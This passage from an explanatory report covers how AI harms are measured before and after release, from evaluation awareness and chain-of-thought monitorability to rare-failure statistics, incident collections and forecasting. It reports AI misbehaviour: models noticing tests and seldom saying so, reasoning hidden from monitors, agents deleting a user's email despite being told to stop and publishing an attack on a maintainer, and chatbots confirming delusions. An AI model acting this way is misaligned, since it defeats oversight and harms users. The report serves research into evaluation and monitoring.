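Williams and colleagues measured the difference by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

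These figures measure only what GPT-5.2 can detect when asked. For evidence of what it was thinking while it worked, the team searched its chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. Such statements appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment tests, depending on the set of tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. Some similarity is expected, because each simulated conversation is real up to the last reply.

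The AI Security Institute published its own findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 per cent of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was. The figure can't be compared with those for GPT-5.2, which come from different tests and measures. But if a model raises the question in nearly every run, an evaluator can't assume that it behaves as it would in ordinary use.

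Searching a model's chain of thought can also miss its awareness of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports earlier tests by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72 per cent and disclosed this in 11 per cent. The newer model was better at recognising tests, but judging by what the two models wrote, awareness had fallen.

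*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the expectation that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially. A false description of the test's purpose moved the score in the opposite direction from a true one.

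This won't hold for every model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum author peralice, reports tentative results from a couple of days' work in which one recent model did change its behaviour when told only that it was being tested. Because the effect can differ in size and direction, evaluators can't correct for it by adjusting every score by a fixed amount.

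Deployment simulation has a related weakness, because its graders read the chain of thought. For instance, they count a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was false. The AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. According to the Chinese report, GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. If the chain of thought no longer shows that a model knew a statement was false, the graders will miss fabricated facts both before and after release, and the forecast could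 match the measured rate even though both are too low.

### Failures too rare for a sample

Suppose each conversation has the same independent chance p of a serious failure. The chance that a test of n conversations shows no failure at all is then:

P(clean test) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the probability that a test of a million conversations will miss it is (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.905. The table gives this probability for other failure rates and test sizes.

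| True failure rate | 520 conversations | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An evaluator who finds no failures can also use the formula to work out how high the failure rate might still be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n conversations without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in n. A million conversations without a failure therefore rule out, at that confidence level, rates above about 1 in 333,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million would take 30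 million.

A failure this rare can still matter. It would happen about once a year with the imagined welfare chatbot, which has 10 million conversations a year, but about once a day in a service with 10 million conversations a day.

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at exactly that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, but 37 per cent of such samples would contain no examples. Finding an unfamiliar behaviour takes more than one example. Using about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misconduct more common than roughly 1 in 35,000, assuming their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

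### What a clean test can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that evaluators should work out which claims a safety benchmark can support. Some critics dismiss benchmarks altogether because they so often miss rare failures, which Kaur argues goes too far. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would almost certainly catch a model that fails 1 per cent of the time. If a model passes all 520, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 174.

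Kaur also asks how much a clean run should change someone's mind about which model they have. Suppose one model fails half as often as another. If their failure rates are 0.5 and 1 per cent, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean run on AdvBench, so a clean run is strong evidence that the evaluator has the safer model. If the rates are 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce one, so a clean run is very weak evidence.

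Kaur argues that a clean run can outweigh an observed failure. She calculates that, at a failure rate of 1 per cent, 520 requests with no failures carry 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 with one. Both results favour the safer model, because a model with a 1 per cent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 requests. The calculation doesn't mean that developers can use a clean benchmark to offset a confirmed dangerous answer. As Kaur also points out, one reproduced failure shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean results can disprove.

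All these figures assume that each request is an independent trial. But benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results in each group, they would carry roughly as much information as 274 independent requests.

If a benchmark's requests don't resemble the ones users make, passing all of them sets no upper limit on a model's failure rate in use, however many there are. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries and found that the benchmarks' requests were over three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The benchmarks' requests might still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests to check this against.

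Red teaming can be more efficient than a benchmark. If a red team would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail to break a safe model as an unsafe one. In Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1 per cent as one unsuccessful attack by this team. If the team would also break 85 per cent of safe models, the ratio is only 1.5. The team should therefore practise on a model known to be unsafe and report how often it succeeds. It should also count a whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

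Developers rarely publish the numbers readers need for these calculations. Across nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. Developers already have these numbers when they run a test, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Testers can measure a rare failure by testing more heavily where it is likely to occur, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the welfare chatbot tells someone to ignore an eviction notice once in 10 million conversations, and only when the person mentions eviction, which happens in 1 conversation in 1,000. The failure rate among conversations that mention eviction is then 1 in 10,000, so the office could replay 100,000 of them and expect to see about ten failures. Multiplying the observed rate by 1 in 1,000, the share of conversations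 that mention eviction, gives an estimate of the rate for all conversations. With a random sample, the office would need 100 million conversations to expect ten failures.

Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for later versions of deployment simulation. It requires knowing which kinds of conversation to check. If the chatbot gives the same advice to people who mention rent arrears but not eviction, the office's estimate will be too low, and the office won't be able to tell from the results.

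Another approach is to extrapolate from test results. In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to make a model misbehave, even when the chance was far too low to show up in a single reply. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added prompts. They extended this trend to forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

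Extrapolation uses information that a count of failures leaves out. If the worst of a thousand prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous advice, a test that records one reply to each prompt will probably find no failures, but the model is still more likely to give such advice than one whose worst chance is 1 in a billion. The forecast holds only if the trend continues and later prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones. A new tool could break both conditions by letting people make requests they had never made before. Deployment simulation has the same problem, and Williams and colleagues recommend continuing to look for rare dangers with other methods. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

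### Counting replies and counting people

Deployment simulation forecasts a model's behavior but not its effects on users. After GPT-5.4's release, 32.1 of every 100,000 replies encouraged emotional reliance. That rate would be the same whether those 32 replies went to 32 people who ignored them or to one person who talks to the chatbot every night. It would also be the same if the replies became more manipulative without becoming more common.

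The replay can't tell these cases apart, because no user reads the new model's reply. It also grades each reply separately, so it may miss harm that builds up over weeks of individually acceptable replies. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, doesn't have its own category among the 20. OpenAI could add one, but it would still need to follow users over time to learn whether the flattery had hurt anyone.

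## Measuring harm after release

Replaying conversations can't show whether a reply hurt anyone, so someone has to monitor systems while people use them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes how far organisations are from agreeing on how to do that. The team, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring, shown here with examples from the invented welfare chatbot.

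| Category | What it checks | Welfare chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Accuracy after the benefit rules change |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Hours when the chatbot was down |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often claimants misread an answer |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Attempts to get at other people's details |
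| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether the office keeps the required records |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects, including on human flourishing | Whether fewer eligible people claim |

Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines for all six. For large-scale impacts, organisations have no settled measures of benefit to people, and nobody can easily track what happens to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Incident logs also miss harm that is spread thinly over many people. Suppose the chatbot's discouraging tone makes each of 200,000 eligible people 1 percentage point less likely to claim. About 2,000 of them would lose money, but nobody could tell from a log which 2,000.

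Rao and colleagues limited their review to monitoring a system and the parts it directly interacts with, leaving out societal indicators and economic trends. This made the work manageable, but a fall in claims would show up in the indicators they left out.

### Records of conversations

Companies that run chatbots have the most detailed records of how people use them, but the conversations are private and too numerous to read. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to deal with both problems for its chatbot, Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out anything that could identify someone. Software then groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any whose description still contains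 private information.

In the team's test, Clio put 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics in the right category. It is also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. But Anthropic's published analysis excludes business customers, so it would not cover a welfare chatbot that an office had built on Claude. Clio also discards small groups, which hides any pattern that affects only a few people, even if it affects them badly. Its privacy protection is also uncertain, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output.

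Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for a harm they call disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. Disempowerment means that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

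The most common severe form was potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the share of conversations that are about software.

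The team also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. The 0.048 per cent amounts to 720 conversations, and a procedure that wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations would flag about 750. The team reports that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule out an error rate that small.

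Users' ratings would be a poor measure of harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on complaints would miss cases in which users were pleased to have a delusion confirmed.

The team examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had just come out, but the rise was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. If a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will rate it to complain about them, and other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of the sample.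 OpenAI's estimates of how many of its users are in distress also come from conversation records.

### Surveys of users

Anthropic's study covers individual conversations with one company's product, whereas a survey can cover everything people use. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. It found that 33 per cent had done so in the past year, including 8 per cent who did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. General assistants such as ChatGPT were the most common choice, at 58 per cent, while products designed for companionship came to only 5 per cent, so an evaluator who studied only companion apps would miss most of this use.

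These figures measure exposure rather than harm. The 4 per cent who use AI this way every day are about 80 people. If daily use seriously harmed 1 in 50 of them, the survey would include one or two such people, too few to distinguish from chance. The question is also broad, since "social interaction" could cover both confiding in ChatGPT every night and joking with a voice assistant.

One participant in NIST's workshops warned that users are likely to ignore a product's pop-up survey questions unless they are unhappy. This would make the service look worse than it is, though the thumbs-up ratings could have the opposite effect.

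### Collections of incidents

Two well-known collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gather cases of harm or near-harm, largely from news reports. Journalists favour cases that are new, emotive or deadly, so such cases are overrepresented in the collections. According to Rao and colleagues, each database also uses its own criteria for what counts as an incident.

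Even within one collection, entries can be hard to add up because one may cover a single mistake and another several hundred. In March 2026, the OECD monitor logged a single entry for a press story about nearly 700 cases of AI systems disregarding instructions. That entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), has an AI-generated summary.

The press story was about a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, with funding from the AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, wanted to find cases that never reach the news. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or surprise, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A language model cut 3.4 million posts to 183,420. A stronger model then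 scored each from 0 to 9 for how credibly it showed an AI system acting against its user's intentions or concealing what it did. Of these, 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

In one case, an agent with access to someone's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user kept telling it to stop. In another, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst losses may have been plain errors. The total also depends on the minimum score for inclusion. An incident could score 5 with partial evidence or some doubt about its credibility, and 516 incidents scored exactly 5. Requiring a 6 would have left 182.

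The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these cases, which supports the team's view that news-based collections miss them. But collecting cases from X is also biased, because a claimant misled by a welfare chatbot is much less likely to post a screenshot than a software developer. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory that grew out of the study had recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026, mostly from software developers.

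The study found that monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't easily explain the increase. But several companies released new agents during those months, and people may have used agents much more. The team couldn't check this because it had no record of how often people used agents without incident.

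Later figures also make a steady rise doubtful. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises a news story that said the observatory counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's number. But it had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. If the observatory counted the same way throughout, the monthly number must have fallen sharply by June and then recovered in July.

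### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a collection is the product of three things:

reported incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose use of the welfare chatbot quadruples in its second year, and the office fixes half of its dangerous errors. A newspaper also runs a series on bad advice from chatbots, so people who lose money this way are more likely to recognise the cause and report it.

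| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| People harmed per million conversations | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| People harmed | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Share of cases reported | 5% | 20% | × 4 |
| Reported incidents | 5 | 40 | × 8 |

Each conversation is now half as risky, although someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the chatbot had become eight times as dangerous. The number of people harmed has still doubled, and the office needs that figure to decide how many advisers to hire to remedy the harm. It needs the rate of harm per conversation to judge whether its fixes worked.

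The rise in incidents on X could have a similar explanation. If people used agents three times as much by March, and each incident was 1.6 times as likely to end up in a convincing post, the count would be 4.8 times as high even if the agents behaved the same way. Those multipliers are invented, but the study can't rule them out. Developers could show how much use grew by publishing how many sessions their agents run each month.

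### Reports required by law

A legal duty to report could make incident counts less dependent on the press. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to harms such as death or serious damage to someone's health. The deadline for reporting an incident is between 2 and 15 days, depending on its type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

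The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the Act's other high-risk duties, also affects the monitoring and reporting duties. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two starting dates for incident reporting, 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists monitoring and reporting as applying to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. A company that sells such products should therefore take legal advice before relying on the later date.

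Separate rules cover general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

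A provider can report only the harm it knows about, and a claimant who misses a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. A chatbot that gives only general advice may well not count as high-risk. The provider also has to judge whether its system contributed to the harm, and the European Commission's draft guidance is meant to explain how. Authorities will have the same trouble turning counts into rates unless they collect the number of uses along with the reports.

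### Finding the cause

Even an accurate rate of harm among users doesn't show that the AI caused the harm. Once everyone has access to a system, people who don't use it may be unusual in other ways, and heavy users may have turned to it because they were already in trouble. Economists have the same problem when they look for AI's effects in employment statistics.

An organisation that controls its own launch can avoid much of this by launching in stages. Suppose the welfare office opens its chatbot in January in half of its regions, chosen at random, and in July in the rest. By spring, missed deadlines have risen from 4.0 to 4.7 per cent in the regions with the chatbot, and from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent in those still waiting. Something else, such as a change in the rules, must explain the 0.4-point rise in the waiting regions. The remaining 0.3 points are probably the chatbot's effect, provided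 that claimants in the waiting regions couldn't use it. The comparison ends in July, so it would miss harm that takes a year to develop. Companies could also stagger the release of a new model or feature, although it is too late to do this for chatbots in general.

After a full launch, the office could match each user with a non-user who has the same age, benefit and history of missed deadlines. This is better than comparing all users with all non-users, but the office can only match people on what it has recorded, which may not include how complicated their cases are.

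For rare and serious harms, evaluators can start from the background rate, which is how often the harm happens anyway. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 20 in every 100,000 people like them are admitted to hospital with psychosis each year. About 2,000 users would be admitted each year, or 38 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Fifty news stories about users admitted with psychosis would not establish that the chatbot raises the risk. If hospital records showed 2,600 admissions among users, the chatbot might have caused the extra 600, but people who are becoming ill might also be more drawn to it. A detailed record of one case can still help, such as by showing that the chatbot encouraged a delusion before the person acted on it.

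Outages sometimes let researchers compare how people behave with and without an AI service. The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a companion service, during outages. The community normally averaged about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose to more than 30 times that. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping. The outage probably caused the surge, because a technical fault cuts everyone off at once, whatever their mood. But people complain when any popular service fails, and those who post may be the most attached users. The outage also shows the effect of losing the chatbot, which could be distressing even if using it did people good.

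### The Societal Resilience team

The AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team gathers evidence of this kind for the UK government. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes the team's remit as monitoring how people and organisations use the most capable AI systems and assessing the risks. The team has four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions such as running energy grids, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system.

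The team maps where people use AI, including uses that their employers haven't approved, and studies which groups are most at risk. It also builds systems for tracking risks and tests possible remedies. Its methods include working out how a harm could arise, collecting data from public websites, and running experiments in which people use AI in realistic settings. It funds outside researchers through the institute's Challenge Fund, which paid for the prototype of the observatory that collects incidents from X.

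As an example of mapping use, the institute classified over 1,000 public interfaces that give AI agents access to financial tools. It found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The results show what agents can do, but not how often they do it or whether anyone has lost money.

The team focuses on serious harms that it thinks it can track. That is reasonable for a small team, but participants in NIST's workshops warned of the "streetlight effect", in which researchers look where data are easiest to find. Fraud leaves bank records and police reports, but people who give up on a benefit after a discouraging answer leave almost no record. To find them, the team would have to survey people who are eligible for the benefit but don't receive it.

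## Comparing a prediction with what happened

Once the welfare office has counted the harm its chatbot did, it can check whether its tests predicted that harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that IEC 31010, an international standard for assessing risk, stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. The office has to prepare for this comparison before launch to make it fair.

### Writing and scoring a forecast

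The office should first record a dated forecast that it can't later change. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls this practice, known as preregistration, "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. OpenAI's registered forecasts from deployment simulation are an exception. The forecast also has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "40 in every 10,000 people who ask about housing benefit will lose a payment within three months because of a wrong answer" rather than "The chatbot is low risk".

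The office should then settle in advance how it will measure the outcome. The marking method can change the result, so a forecaster who could choose it afterwards could make many forecasts look right. Gringras re-marked model answers with a simple keyword search for refusals instead of a language model. Relying on the keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, a benchmark's own marking method rated 97 per cent of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe.

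The office also needs a simple forecast for comparison, to see whether its tests improve on it. Suppose it is about to replace its chatbot with a new version. The simplest forecast is that the new version will harm people as often as the old one did. These invented figures show the number of people harmed per 10,000 users.

| Benefit | Old version (rival forecast) | Forecast from tests | New version, actual |
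|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Disability | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Unemployment | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Pension | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The tests got the direction right for housing and disability but wrong for unemployment, and they forecast a fall for pensions that didn't happen. To measure the size of the errors, the office could divide the larger of the forecast and actual figures by the smaller for each outcome. The tests were then off by an average factor of 1.41 (geometric mean) and the rival by 1.37, so the rival was slightly more accurate. If the office adds up the differences instead, the tests were off by 21 people and the rival by 37. The tests did better on this measure because they predicted most of the rise in housing, where the most people were harmed. An office that wants to know how many people will need help should use the second measure, and should choose it before seeing the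 results. Even then, four outcomes are too few to show whether a difference in accuracy is due to skill or luck.

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as an 80 per cent chance that complaints will rise. These are usually judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if complaints rise and 0.64 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, which is whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. An office that wants to take its forecasters' probabilities at face value should therefore check calibration separately.

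### Harms without an agreed measure

Missed payments are recorded, but some harms have no agreed measure. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to developers losing control of an AI system, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They rated each study on three kinds of validity, which did not include criterion validity. Criterion validity is agreement with an established outside measure, and it includes predictive validity. They left it out because no such measure exists for these properties.

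None of the 19 studies earned a high rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to earn that rating when studying the most dangerous properties. Researchers shouldn't release a model onto the internet to see whether it can spread, for example. The review's overall verdict, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", describes the quality of the evidence on models up to mid-2025. Later events can't be used to score the verdict because it isn't a probability.

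Without a measure of harm, researchers often compare one test with another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks, with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found that scores on the two tests correlated at 0.72. As Wang and colleagues say, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result shows only that the two tests agree. A better substitute for a measure of harm would be a milder outcome that occurs in use, such as an agent deleting files against instructions, although someone would still have to show that it is related to the more serious harm.

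### Models that never reach the public

A developer that holds back every model with a bad score also loses the evidence that could show its test works. The worst models harm nobody, because nobody uses them. The released models all have similar scores, so differences in harm between them depend mostly on other things, such as who uses them. Statisticians call this range restriction, and its effect on a correlation is:

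r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between test failures and harm that would appear if the developer released every model, and r′ is the correlation among the models it does release. The spread of scores among released models, divided by the spread among all models, is u. If the true correlation is 0.6 and selection halves the spread, so that u = 0.5, then:

r′ = 0.3 ÷ √(1 − 0.36 + 0.09) = 0.3 ÷ 0.854 = 0.35

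The weaker correlation makes a useful test look weak, and it is also harder to detect. By the usual standards, detecting a correlation of 0.6 takes about 20 models. Detecting one of 0.35 takes about 60, which is more than a single developer is likely to release under comparable conditions.

If a developer published the test scores of the models it held back, researchers could calculate u and use it to estimate r from r′. The calculation assumes that the developer selected models by their test scores and that harm rises linearly with test failures, with equal scatter throughout. Nobody can check the assumption about harm for models that were never in use.

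A test that is too easy causes a similar problem without any selection. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public comparison of models. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, and almost every model passed almost every item. Scores that barely differ can't predict which model will do more harm, even if the questions are well written.

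### Heeded warnings and changing use

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose the office forecasts from its tests that wrong answers about appeal deadlines will harm 100 people in a year. It then passes all questions about these deadlines to an adviser, and only 5 people are harmed. The forecast looks 20 times too high, but acting on it may have prevented harm to 95 people.

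The office can avoid this confusion by writing two forecasts, one for the chatbot as tested and one for the chatbot with the fix. It can check the second forecast against the year's results. To check the first, it can also send real deadline questions to the unfixed chatbot and have advisers mark the answers, without showing them to the people who asked. This would show how often the unfixed chatbot would have been wrong, but not how many people would have acted on its answers.

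A good test result can also lead to decisions that make its prediction less accurate. If the office closes its telephone line because the chatbot got 98 per cent of the test questions right, claimants lose the advisers who would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

People may start to use the system differently even if nobody reacts to the forecast. Suppose the office forecast 10 million conversations and 100 people harmed, but the actual figures were 30 million and 240. The forecast total was less than half the true figure, even though the tests slightly overestimated the harm per conversation. The office can see that its mistake was about use only if it forecasts use and the rate of harm separately.

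The system around the model may also change. Gringras tested six models directly and inside three kinds of "scaffold", software that organises a model's work. Two scaffolds made little difference on average. The third, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. On questions about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This is partly because splitting the task removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so the scaffold changed the test as well as the model's behaviour. Still, a developer who builds an agent around a model can't assume that the model's old scores apply, or correct them all by the same amount.

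### What reviews of safety benchmarks found

Many benchmarks lack a clear link to harm that could support a forecast. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 (38 per cent) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or societal standards. Having such a basis doesn't establish a link with outcomes, because developers can take a benchmark's categories from a law without checking whether failing the test is linked to harm. Yu and colleagues also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks test only for predefined, known risks, and only 34 per cent specify which risks they leave out. They coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative.

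Benchmarks can also disagree about the same harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compares five benchmarks that all draw their categories from AI companies' usage policies. They ranked 13 openly available models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but agreed far less on hate, harassment and violence (0.39), political campaigning (0.37) and privacy (0.29). If two benchmarks rank models differently on privacy, at most one ranking can match the order of the harm the models cause.

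Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found that benchmarks are less useful for evaluating deployed systems than they are meant to be. The developers said it is hard to get people to agree on whether an answer is safe. Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the low agreement on privacy and hate is what one would expect if they were widespread.

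### Safety scores and general capability

Even a safety score that predicts harm may add nothing to what a developer could predict from the model's general capability. To investigate this, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated how closely it tracked various safety scores across chat models, with higher safety scores meaning safer behaviour.

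| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

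About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But the more capable models also did worse on sycophancy and knew more about weapons, so a forecast that treats capability as safety would be wrong about both.

Later research found that safety scores don't all measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Three factors explained 77 per cent of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single factor explained 47 per cent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an overall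 safety score could hide harm to people who are refused help they need. Finding three factors doesn't show that each is separate from capability.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether safety scores help predict success beyond what capability predicts. Across 20 models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. After adjusting for knowledge, they detected no link between any of three safety scores and success at these tasks. But the study was small, and was likely to detect a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or more. The team had already seen a small sample give a misleading result. The correlation between two of its safety scores was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18.

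All of these studies compare tests with other tests. It is still unknown whether a safety score predicts harm to people better than general capability does.

### Finding hazards and forecasting harm

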